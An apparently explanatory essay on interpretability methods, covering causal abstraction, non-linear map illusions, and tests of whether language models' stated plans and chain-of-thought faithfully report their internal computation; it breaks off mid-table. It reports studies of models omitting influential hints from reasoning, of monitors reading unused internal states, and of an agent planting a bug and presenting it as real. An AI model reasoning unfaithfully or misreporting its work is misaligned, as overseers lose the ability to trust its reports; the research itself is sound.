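An automaton for a daily errand might have four states: *A* (ready to start), *B* (key in hand), *C* (shed open) and *D* (ladder in hand). It moves from *A* to *B* to *C* to *D*, then returns to *A*. A stone warming on a sunny windowsill also changes state, since its exact physical state differs from one minute to the next. We call the stone's states $p_1$ to $p_8$.

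| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the stone | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $p_5$ | $p_6$ | $p_7$ | $p_8$ |
| State of the automaton | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* |

If we define *A* as "$p_1$ or $p_5$", *B* as "$p_2$ or $p_6$", and so on, the stone always moves from *A* to *B*, and the laws of physics explain why. By this standard, the stone has run the errand twice. For any other four-state automaton, we could choose labels under which the stone would count as having run that one instead.

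The argument works only if the stone never returns to exactly the same physical state. Putnam thought this was true of any object exposed to outside influences. He accepted that inputs and outputs limit the argument, since a stone doesn't answer requests. But he argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs would realise every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Ann, who understands a hundred sentences by a hundred separate rules, would then have the same internal structure as Ben, who uses about twenty states.

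David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that Putnam's labels cover only what the stone actually did. A plan also implies what would have happened in other circumstances. If the shed had been open, the errand would have gone from *A* to *D* without the key, and nothing about the stone corresponds to that. Chalmers therefore required an implementation to make the right transitions from every state and under every input, including those that never occur.

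He recognised that this requirement was still too weak for an automaton without inputs. Imagine a device with a clock and a dial that can be set to 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose we label its state *B* when the dial is at 2 and the clock is at zero, *C* a minute later, and so on. If someone had set the dial to 3 instead, the device would have started at *C* and moved to *D*. The device makes the right transition from every starting state, even though it only stores a number and counts minutes.

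Chalmers's full answer, as Geiger and colleagues summarise it, requires that researchers be able to divide the physical system into separate parts whose causal relationships match those between the parts of the computation. For the ladder plan, the system would need a separate part for each of $G$, $S$, $K$, $O$ and $L$, and changing only the part for $S$ would have to change the part for $K$ as the equations imply. The match would have to hold for all 32 combinations of the five variables' values. A clock and a dial don't meet this requirement because they have no part for the state of the shed.

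The strict version of causal abstraction meets both of Chalmers's requirements if each variable has its own group of neurons. If researchers use an alignment map instead, the separate parts are coordinates they constructed, and a sufficiently flexible map can yield whatever parts are required to match the plan.

### When the map does the computing

Geiger and colleagues discuss two small circuits that show how this happens. A lamp has four switches in two pairs. It should light if the switches match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious method uses two intermediate variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does, and lights the lamp if they are equal.

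Suppose a network does something else. It stores $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and works out the final answer, $D_2$, from all four switches in one step. The lamp then copies $D_2$. No single state records whether the second pair matches, but a map can produce one:

$$\phi(D_1, D_2) = (D_1,\ \text{1 if } D_1 = D_2,\ \text{otherwise } 0)$$

The second coordinate always equals $B_2$. In a base run where both pairs match, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 1, the coordinates are (1, 1) and the lamp is on. In a source run where neither pair matches, $D_1$ is 0, $D_2$ is 1 and the coordinates are (0, 0). Copying the second coordinate from the source run into the base run gives (1, 0), which converts back to $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, so the lamp goes off. The obvious method gives the same result when only the first pair matches, and every other swap also agrees with it.

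The lamp went off because the conversion back from the new coordinates compared 1 with 0 and wrote the result into $D_2$. In the obvious method, the circuit itself makes that comparison. Geiger and colleagues regard the two circuits as two ways of dividing one system into variables, each with its own set of permitted interventions. But the swaps don't show whether the network itself compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

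### A proof that any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues' proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* extends this trick to almost any network and algorithm. It makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. All finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- From any layer, some set of activations will lead to each possible output.
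- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The robot example illustrates the idea of the proof. Each request produces different activations, so the activations determine which request the model read, and therefore the plan's value for $S$. A map can then put that value in one coordinate and use the others to identify the request.

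When researchers swap in $S = 1$ from another run, the coordinates describe the original request with an open shed. The inverse map computes what the plan would do in that case and outputs activations that make the later layers do it. Because the inputs are countable, there are enough possible activations to give each combination of coordinate values its own, which keeps the map invertible. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

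The network only has to keep requests distinct and be able to produce every command. The map contains the plan, including its consequences in situations that never arose, so more counterfactual tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts does not help either, because the map's coordinates are separate by design.

The fifth assumption sets one limit. When researchers swap nothing, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network behaves as usual, so a map cannot hide that a robot fetches the key in ordinary runs when the shed is open.

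### Perfect scores from random networks

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it with limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping in the value from a sentence with the other order should change the answer to "Kristi".

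They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and intervened at the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size. The match was perfect even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It was worse for the two smallest models after training, perhaps because their activations became harder for the map to use late in training.

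The proof doesn't cover a network that fails the task, so these results go beyond it. They are less strange than they sound, because a network with random weights can still preserve the information in a sentence, and a trained map can learn to recover that information and use it to steer the output towards the right name.

Sutter and colleagues also used small networks that had to judge whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, a task much like the lamp example. Non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect match in every layer, but linear maps gave a much worse one in the third layer, which alone might suggest that the network no longer held the comparisons there in a usable form. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights. One proposed algorithm, which copies the first item and then works out the answer, stayed near 50% with every kind of map.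 Further tests suggested that the networks did encode the first item, so the researchers think their maps were too small. Failing to find a variable is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks it.

### Several explanations for one network

According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of it.

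Two algorithms that match the same network may both be correct. In the equality task, non-linear maps matched the networks almost perfectly to an algorithm that compares both pairs separately, and to one that compares only the first pair separately. The second algorithm only leaves out a detail of the first. The two accounts of the lamp disagree more seriously, because only one of them has a variable for the second pair.

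Disagreements about a plan matter only if they would lead to different actions. Suppose one map supports "skip the key if the shed is open" and another supports "skip the key if the user is standing by the shed". If the user was standing by the shed in every recorded run where it was open, both maps could score 100%. A run in which the shed is open and the user is indoors would separate them. If one plan matches two parts of a network, we also need to know which part the model uses. A monitoring tool attached to an unused part might show "shed open" while the model acted on something else.

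### What linear maps let through

The most common fix is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the trick with the lamp, because no weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ has one value when they are equal and another whenever they differ. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they do not always do this, such as findings that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map could miss a plan stored in such a form.

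*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find structure that a model doesn't use. A map can link a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that changes the output, even though the model doesn't connect the two directions. This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the second direction can be active in ordinary runs.

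For example, suppose the robot's controller has two numbers at some layer:

- $a$ is −1 if the shed is shut and 1 if it is open. Later layers ignore it.
- $b$ is 0.5 if the user wants extra equipment and −0.5 if not. It slightly affects how ready the robot is to fetch things.

Later layers process the user's words again and compute 1 if the shed is shut and −1 if it is open. They add $b$ to this value, and the robot fetches the key if the total is above zero. The robot therefore follows its stated condition, but $a$ does not affect whether it fetches the key.

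Now let the map be the linear function $\phi(a, b) = (a,\ a+b)$. In a base run with a shut shed and $b = 0.5$, the coordinates are (−1, −0.5). Copying the first coordinate from a run with an open shed gives (1, −0.5). Converting back gives $a = 1$ and $b = -1.5$. The total falls from 1.5 to −0.5, and the robot skips the key. Every other swap also gives the result the plan predicts, so $a$ would score 100% as the plan's variable $S$.

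In this example, $b$ ends up outside its normal range, which might alert researchers. Sutter and colleagues note that this may not always happen, because the altered activations may resemble ones the model computes for other inputs. A map that only rotated the space could not change $b$ enough to work in every run here, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

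In one experiment, researchers trained maps to make a subject's gender control whether Pythia-1B followed it with a singular or plural verb, as if English required "the woman are". Rotations had some effect, but maps that also applied a linear transformation to two coordinates worked much better. English has no such rule, so a competent model should not be using one.

Their other example is more worrying because researchers had proposed it as a real mechanism. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column. If Llama-3.1-8B has an internal variable for carrying, replacing its value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but swaps using the slightly more flexible maps controlled the answer well.

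Several results suggest that the model was not using the two directions Sutter and colleagues found. Removing them left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% after removing two random directions. Another part of the model may have compensated, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Sutter and colleagues could also make the same carrying signal change the sum by amounts other than 10, although a carried 1 can only add 10. The model might still represent carrying in some other form.

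They also propose a geometric check, in which researchers move activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map found and record the output at each. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce matching verbs. In the spurious cases, both kinds of input lay in a region where the output did not change, and they differed along one diagonal of the space while the output varied along the other.

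### Simple maps, new cases and untrained networks

Researchers could penalise complicated maps rather than ban them. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. The model began to learn the task with the names at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly from the start. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached a perfect match. Linear maps came close only once training was complete, and their match roughly followed the model's accuracy. This suggests that training made the relevant information simpler to extract.

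To turn this into a score, someone would have to decide how much accuracy to deduct for each extra layer. Suppose a one-layer map scores 85% and an eight-layer map 100%. With a fixed deduction per layer, the one-layer map wins if the deduction is more than about 2.1 points, and the eight-layer map wins if it is less. Nothing in the network determines the right deduction, and the similar debate about probes never settled the question. Anyone who uses such a penalty also assumes that real mechanisms are simple to describe, and so could reject a real but complicated one. The penalty would not rule out the map $(a,\ a+b)$, which is about as simple as a map can be.

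Testing a map on new cases is a stronger check against memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor, a problem that testing on new sentences with familiar names had not revealed. For the robot, researchers might train the map on errands for the ladder and test it on errands for the hedge trimmer, or on sheds described in new words. They could also find $S$ by watching whether the robot fetches the key, then check whether the same swap changes its answer when asked if the shed is locked.

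This assumes that the model uses one state across all these cases. A model with a separate state for each tool would fail, even if it always followed the stated plan. The map may also fail because it overfitted, even though the network has the right state. But a spurious feature can pass if both of its directions work in the new cases. The gender and carrying features passed tests on examples held out of training.

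As with probes, researchers should compare the score with an untrained copy's score. The match in the names task fails this test. A large gap between the two scores is better evidence, but training changes many things at once. It may create one direction for "shed open" and another that affects fetching without connecting them, and a spurious feature would then appear only in the trained network. Researchers can also use a nonsense plan as a control. If they can make the robot's key depend on whether the user said "please", they should trust a similar result for the shed less.

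### Whether the match helps the model succeed

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers another repair, which is to count a match between internal states and something else towards representation only if the system exploits it. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams (2025) applies this condition to language models and divides it into two requirements.

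One condition is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing responds to the internal relation. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to mirror something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to them. The other condition is success relevance, which means that the system does better because of the match. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror the distances between asteroids, and the brain might respond to the distances between the patterns, but the match would not help the frog catch flies.

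Williams suggests testing rival matches against each other. A model that names capital cities might have states that mirror the political facts, or states that mirror which cities and countries people mention together. These two patterns differ for Australia, because people may well mention it with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

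The result depends on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, "Warsaw" would still be the likely next word but no longer the true answer. Williams argues that training decides which answer counts as success. A model trained only to predict text succeeds by giving the likely word, while a model rewarded for honest and helpful answers can have the task of giving the true one.

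In an experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed a model's activations away from those that a probe associated with a city's real location. The model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that the researchers did not test a rival match, such as one between the activations and patterns of word use. They also scored the answers for truth, although the model had been trained only to predict text.

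The robot's state $S$ might track whether the shed is open or only whether the request contains the word "open". Researchers can distinguish the two with a request like "my brother took the padlock off", which implies that the shed is open without using the word. They could also adjust the state to fit the facts more closely in some runs and the wording in others, and count how often the robot goes for the key unnecessarily or arrives at a locked door without it.

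Shea's requirement would rule out the random networks, which have no success to explain, and the number $a$, which later layers ignore. But it assumes that researchers know what the model is trying to achieve. A stated plan names its goal, so they can measure success by that. If the model has not stated its plan, they have less evidence of what its goal is. If a model planned to copy the key, which its trainers had never rewarded, the state behind the plan might make the model less successful by the trainers' standard, and a test based on that standard would miss the plan.

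### What a structural claim about a plan should report

The table lists what researchers would need to report with a claim that the robot's controller has the structure of the ladder plan.

| What to report | A result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| The plan's equations, the layers and text positions searched, and how many alternatives the researchers tried | They found the match after trying forty versions of the plan |
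| Behaviour in ordinary runs, including runs where the shed starts open | The robot often fetches the key when the shed is open |
| Accuracy for each variable on swaps that should change something | Swaps of $G$ work, but swaps of $S$ rarely do |
| The type of map, and the scores of simpler ones | Only an eight-layer map finds $S$ |
| Scores for an untrained copy and for a nonsense plan | Either scores about as well as the real test |
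| Scores for new tools, places and wordings | The match holds only for the ladder |
| Behaviour after removing the directions found, and where ordinary inputs lie in the map's space | The robot still skips the key when the shed is open, and both kinds of input lie where the output does not change |
| The best rival plan, and a run in which the two predict different actions | The robot follows the rival |

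## Testing whether the statement reports the internal plan

Suppose the household robot's controller has passed every structural test. Replacing its internal state with the one for an open shed makes the robot skip the key, an untrained copy of the network fails the same test, and the best rival plan predicts the wrong actions. Before the robot moved, the model also wrote that it would fetch the key, open the shed and take the ladder. The statement correctly describes a real internal plan, but that plan may have played no part in producing the statement.

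A sensible plan is easy to guess. Anyone who reads that the ladder is in a locked shed can predict that the robot will fetch the key first. If the robot does this on 95 errands out of 100, a model that based its statements only on how people describe such errands would be right 95 times. Only the other five errands, on which the robot might go in through a window, could show whether the model was reporting its internal plan or guessing.

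Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it added numbers by the schoolbook method. This was wrong, so the mismatch with its traced computation was easy to see. If the model had happened to use that method, its explanation would have been correct, but the model would still have been imitating an explanation rather than reporting its own computation.

People have similar trouble. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. Outside that kind of thinking, people often invent an account of what they did. In experiments on "choice blindness", for example, people who are given the option they rejected often don't notice, and then explain why they chose it. Visual illusions can also change what people report seeing without changing how they move their hands.

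### Requirements for an introspective report

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) sets four requirements for a genuine report of an internal state:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It is grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. If the state had been different, the description would have been different too.
3. The influence is internal. It does not pass through words that the model has already written and can reread.
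4. The model has some internal representation of being in that state, and does not simply translate the state into words.

The first two together make a statement faithful. The third matters most partway through a task, when a model can describe its plan by rereading what it wrote at the start.

The fourth is the hardest to test. A "ladder" state might make the model write "ladder" in an announcement, a shopping list or a story, even if nothing in the network marks the ladder as something the robot is about to fetch. An announcement produced this way could still be useful to the robot's owner, who mainly needs to know that a different plan would have led to a different announcement.

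### Changing the state before the model writes

The earlier experiment with the rake can be adapted to test whether the model's statement about the key is grounded in the state that steers the robot. Suppose the user's request implies that the shed is locked. The model normally writes that it will fetch the key, open the shed and take the ladder, and the robot does so. The test then has four parts:

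1. After the model has read the request, and before it writes anything, researchers replace its shed state with one from a run in which the shed was open.
2. They let the model write its plan and act on it. They record whether the plan mentions the key and whether the robot fetches it.
3. They repeat the swap but replace the new written plan with the original one, which mentions the key. In a further run, they have the model act without writing a plan.
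4. They leave the state alone and insert a written plan that skips the key.

| Statement after the swap | Action after the swap | Action with the original plan put back | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the key | Skips the key | Skips the key | The state shapes the statement, and steers the robot without help from the text |
| Leaves out the key | Skips the key | Fetches the key | The state shapes the statement, and the robot follows the text |
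| Leaves out the key | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | The state affects only what the model writes |
| Mentions the key | Skips the key | Skips the key | The state steers the robot, and the statement has another source |
| Mentions the key | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | The model does not use this state, or it has another copy |
| Abandons the errand | Does nothing | Does nothing | The swap removed the goal or disrupted the model |

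The fourth part shows how much the text alone influences what the robot does. If both the state and the text have an influence, the robot might skip the key in most runs with the altered state and in a few runs with only the altered text.

When researchers replace the text with the original plan, the network computes new activations as it processes that plan, and the word "key" may lead it to represent the shed as shut again. If the robot then fetches the key, it may be responding to this new internal state. Researchers can check this by holding the network's representation of the shed at "open" throughout the inserted text.

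The statement and the action also have to change in the same runs. Suppose the swap changes each of them in 60 of 100 runs. If they respond independently, both will change in about 36 runs (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), and the statement will not match the action in about 48. If both change in 57 runs, there will be only 6 mismatches. A researcher who reported only the two 60% rates would miss this difference.

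### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers without access to a model's activations can still test its stated reasoning by changing the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

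When a model changes its answer to match a hint without mentioning the hint, that is good evidence that its reasoning left out something that influenced the answer. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence that the reasoning reports what influenced the answer, because the model can copy the hint from the prompt. The hint can also affect the reasoning and the answer separately, so the test cannot show whether one internal state produced both.

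The same method could reveal an omission in the robot's plan. If the user remarks that the neighbours always use a stepladder, and the robot then brings one, the plan should mention the neighbours. But a plan that leaves them out may still list the right steps in the right order, so the omission is more about why the model chose the plan than about what it will do.

### Written steps as causes of the action

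Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study models that look at camera images, write some reasoning and then choose a path for a car. The reasoning has three steps: a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping". Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful if these steps are causal mediators, meaning that the scene affects the car's path only through them. Suppose researchers overwrite the last step with a manoeuvre $m$. If $s$ is the scene, $w$ the two earlier steps and $y$ the path, the model must satisfy

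$$P(y \mid s,\, w,\, \text{manoeuvre set to } m) = P(y \mid m)$$

The right side does not contain $s$, so the camera image has no other way to influence the path. If researchers overwrite "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even where it would otherwise have gone straight. If they overwrite an earlier step, the change must affect the path only through the steps the model writes afterward.

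A robot that met this standard would fetch the key whenever its written plan included that step. Its owner could rely on the text, but the text would be the plan rather than a report of one, and the model might have had no plan before it started writing. The standard is also stricter than an owner would want, because a robot that found the shed door open could not skip the key until the model had written something new.

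Foutter and colleagues consider the overwriting test impractical as a training signal, so they train for consistency, a weaker property. A second model checks five pairs of items, such as whether the justification fits the scene and whether the path fits the manoeuvre. A mechanistically faithful model would pass all five checks, but so could a model that chose its path in some other way and wrote a matching justification. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the starting model passed all five checks in 27.7% of cases. This rose to 43.4% after training only for accurate paths, and to 61.4% after training for consistency as well, though the paths were then slightly less accurate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the labels for training the checker and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular judgements.

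They also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes, and counted how often the reasoning and the path both responded appropriately. The model trained for consistency did this in five scenes (7.6%) and the one trained only on paths in three (4.5%), too few to show a real difference. In one scene, the path-trained model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

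### Concepts behind the reasoning and the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look inside the model instead. They gave five open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, questions from four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. With one sparse autoencoder for both runs, the researchers listed the features active at the position of the answer and found those that the two runs shared. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of its answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

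$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \text{unaltered}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \text{shared features removed})$$

The runs usually shared many features, but the amount of overlap hardly predicted how much the probability dropped when the shared features were removed. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median drop, compared with 50% expected by chance. Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability almost as much as removing the same number of the strongest features. Removing random features found in only one run had almost no effect.

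Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop as evidence that the written reasoning is faithful, but reasoning composed after the model has chosen its answer could also produce a large drop. A model might settle on answer B as soon as it reads the question, then write reasoning to justify B. Both runs would then contain concepts that favour B, and removing those concepts from the direct run would lower B's probability. The researchers report checks that the shared features are not just features for the answer, but concepts from the question could still favour B in both runs.

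They also found that some causally important shared concepts never appeared in the written reasoning. These omissions are not always misleading. For a question about Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma-2-9B included one for examination-style text, but a person explaining an answer would probably not mention that the question came from an exam either. An omission from a stated plan is serious when knowing the missing information would change what a reader expects to happen.

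### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that starts from what a model could say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how a small change to each number in an activation vector at layer $\ell$ would change each number in the final-layer vector, at the same position or a later one. The researchers average these tables over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts:

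$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual conversion from its final vector to word probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score for each token. Ranking these scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Each word has its own direction, which is the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$.

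Because the lens averages over prompts, it can miss a direction that matters in only a few of them. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, one direction raises the score of "ladder" by 0.5 in every prompt, while another raises it by 3 in a single prompt and has no effect in the rest. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.003, so the lens would pick out the first and miss the second. A state that represented the ladder only on this particular errand could therefore guide the robot's actions without appearing in the lens.

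Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of its layers, and they give the next word in the last few. In the layers between, they often contain words that are in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, the list includes "spider" when the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is".

The lens gives only single tokens, whereas natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences about an activation. The lens also doesn't show how the words are related. A list containing "key", "shed" and "open" would fit both a plan to open the shed with the key and a plan to skip the key if the shed is open.

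To replace one word with another, the researchers measure how strongly an activation $h$ contains the two directions, exchange those amounts and leave the rest alone. If $V$ holds the two directions as columns, $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse and $\sigma$ exchanges two numbers, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^\dagger h$$

An activation with 4 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" would end up with 1 unit of "fight" and 4 of "light".

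One test used a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night,". The model's second line was "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. When "fight" was replaced with "light" in the model's internal state, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

The new ending is unsurprising because the researchers had strengthened a direction defined by its tendency to produce "light". The change to "morning" is better evidence of planning because they did not choose the direction for its effect on that word, although the directions for related words may overlap. This is only one example and, as in the earlier couplet studies, the model did not state its rhyme in advance.

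### When reports follow the lens and behaviour does not

In another experiment, reported in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. The internal representation could have tracked the answer without affecting it, but when the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in that representation, the model named rugby. Across fourteen categories, such as animals and countries, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

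The researchers then told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and wrote the start of its reply, claiming to have detected one. Without a planted thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the user's message, it named lightning, and it named the added concept in most trials. It did not write "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the direction did more than make the model write the word as soon as it could. This shows that the added state can determine what the model names, but not that the model would have noticed anything without prompting, because the researchers had already written the claim of detection.

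In both experiments, the model only names a sport, so there is no later behaviour to check its report against. Gurnee and colleagues come closer to a joint test by making the same swap before different tasks. In some experiments, the model reads a Spanish passage and they replace "Spanish" with "French". In others, it reads text with fixed-width lines and they replace numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

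| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| State the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Continue the text and break the line | Breaks at about the right width | Breaks at the same place |

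The pattern was similar across eight passages for the language tasks and eleven for the line tasks. The model must have some representation of Spanish to continue in Spanish, and of line length to break the line correctly, but the states that determine its answers about language and line length differ from those that guide its writing. If someone asked the altered model which language it would write in next, its answer might well be French even though it then continued in Spanish.

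In the line-breaking task, the lens shows no numbers unless the model has to report or reason about the count. Gurnee and colleagues describe computations like this as automatic. If the robot had fetched the key on thousands of training errands, fetching it might also have become automatic, and the model's account of the errand would then come from states that no longer controlled the errand.

The study also shows how strongly inserted text can steer what a model writes next. The researchers found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example better animal welfare or lower food costs. When they then started its answer with the other outcome, the model argued for that outcome in 88% of cases. When the inserted text contained a factual error or attributed an obviously wrong preference to someone else, the model argued for the text in only 3% of cases.

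Right after the unwanted choice, the lens often showed "BUT" in capitals, though the model almost never objected in its output. This readout alone does not show that the "BUT" state had any effect. Because of this behaviour, the robot experiment needs several kinds of replacement text. A model that follows a harmless plan to fetch an unnecessary key might resist one that begins by wrongly stating that the ladder is in the kitchen.

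Leaving out the written plan can also mislead, because the model may then rely more heavily on an internal plan than it does on an ordinary task. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems if it could write out its working. They suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

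### How much of the match is built in

The lens selects internal states that the model tends to put into words, so it is bound to find some that affect what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues accept that lens readouts and verbal reports should be related "by construction", and Dehaene and Naccache describe reportability as "the very thing the J-space was built to capture", where the J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few lens directions. A scoreboard in Anthropic's sense, meaning a state with no effect on the output, would never have appeared in the lens because its Jacobian is zero. The sport experiment confirms that the method works on new prompts, but its success was less surprising than a complete failure would have been.

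The researchers tried to avoid the problem by recording the model's activations when someone asked about a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This shows that a small part of what the model represents about a concept largely determines what it says. However, the researchers chose that part using directions that affect speech, so the result does not fully answer the objection.

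The effects on reasoning follow much less directly from how the directions were chosen. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer from 8 to 6, although the "ant" direction was not chosen for its effect on "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model still had to work out the answer, even if the "ant" direction contained some of the "6" direction. States that the lens selected for speech therefore also help the model reason silently.

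Finding a word from a stated plan in the lens does not establish that the statement reports the plan the model acts on. Suppose "ladder" appears in the lens just before the model announces that it will fetch the ladder. The word could be there only because the model is about to write it, while other states, which the lens does not show, send the robot to the shed.

The direction for a single word can have different effects at different layers. Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment, prompted by their suggestions, in which the model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country this implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in later layers made the model less likely to write "France" in both tasks. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected naming the implied country, but the model failed to avoid "France" about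 five times as often when asked for a different one. Testing only whether the model could name the implied country would not have revealed this effect in the earlier layers.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by choosing the state without using speech. They could look for a direction in the model's activations that predicts where the robot goes on errands with no announcement, check that changing it redirects the robot, and only then test whether the same change alters what the model announces. Any effect on the announcement would then be a finding rather than a result of how they chose the state.

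The overlap also complicates attempts to detect unfaithful reasoning with the lens. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) applied the lens throughout the written reasoning of a Qwen3 and a Llama 3.1 model, and trained a classifier to separate reasoning labelled faithful from that labelled unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644 respectively, and guessing would score 0.5.

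These methods included probes and a language model that judged the text, but the main comparison had no classifier trained on the text alone. Such a baseline matters because the lens tends to show words the model is about to write, and faithful and unfaithful reasoning may simply use different words. For instance, the readouts for faithful reasoning stayed closer to the terms of the problem, a difference that a text classifier might also detect. The researchers did not alter the model for this test, so the scores are evidence only of co-occurrence.

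### Training on reflections that never take place

If the internal states that determine what a model would say also guide its behaviour, changing what it would say should change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with "counterfactual reflection training" on Claude Haiku 4.5. They let the model work on each of ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random point and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

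To produce the training answers, the researchers gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, and asked it to reflect on the task in its own words. They then removed the principles and trained the model only to reproduce the reflection, with no direct training on how to continue the task.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model had to summarise its progress, and a score of 1 meant presenting the planted bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase a lawyer's fees. On both tests, lower scores mean more honest responses. The researchers also removed the lens directions for words about ethics and reflection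 that had become more active after training, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
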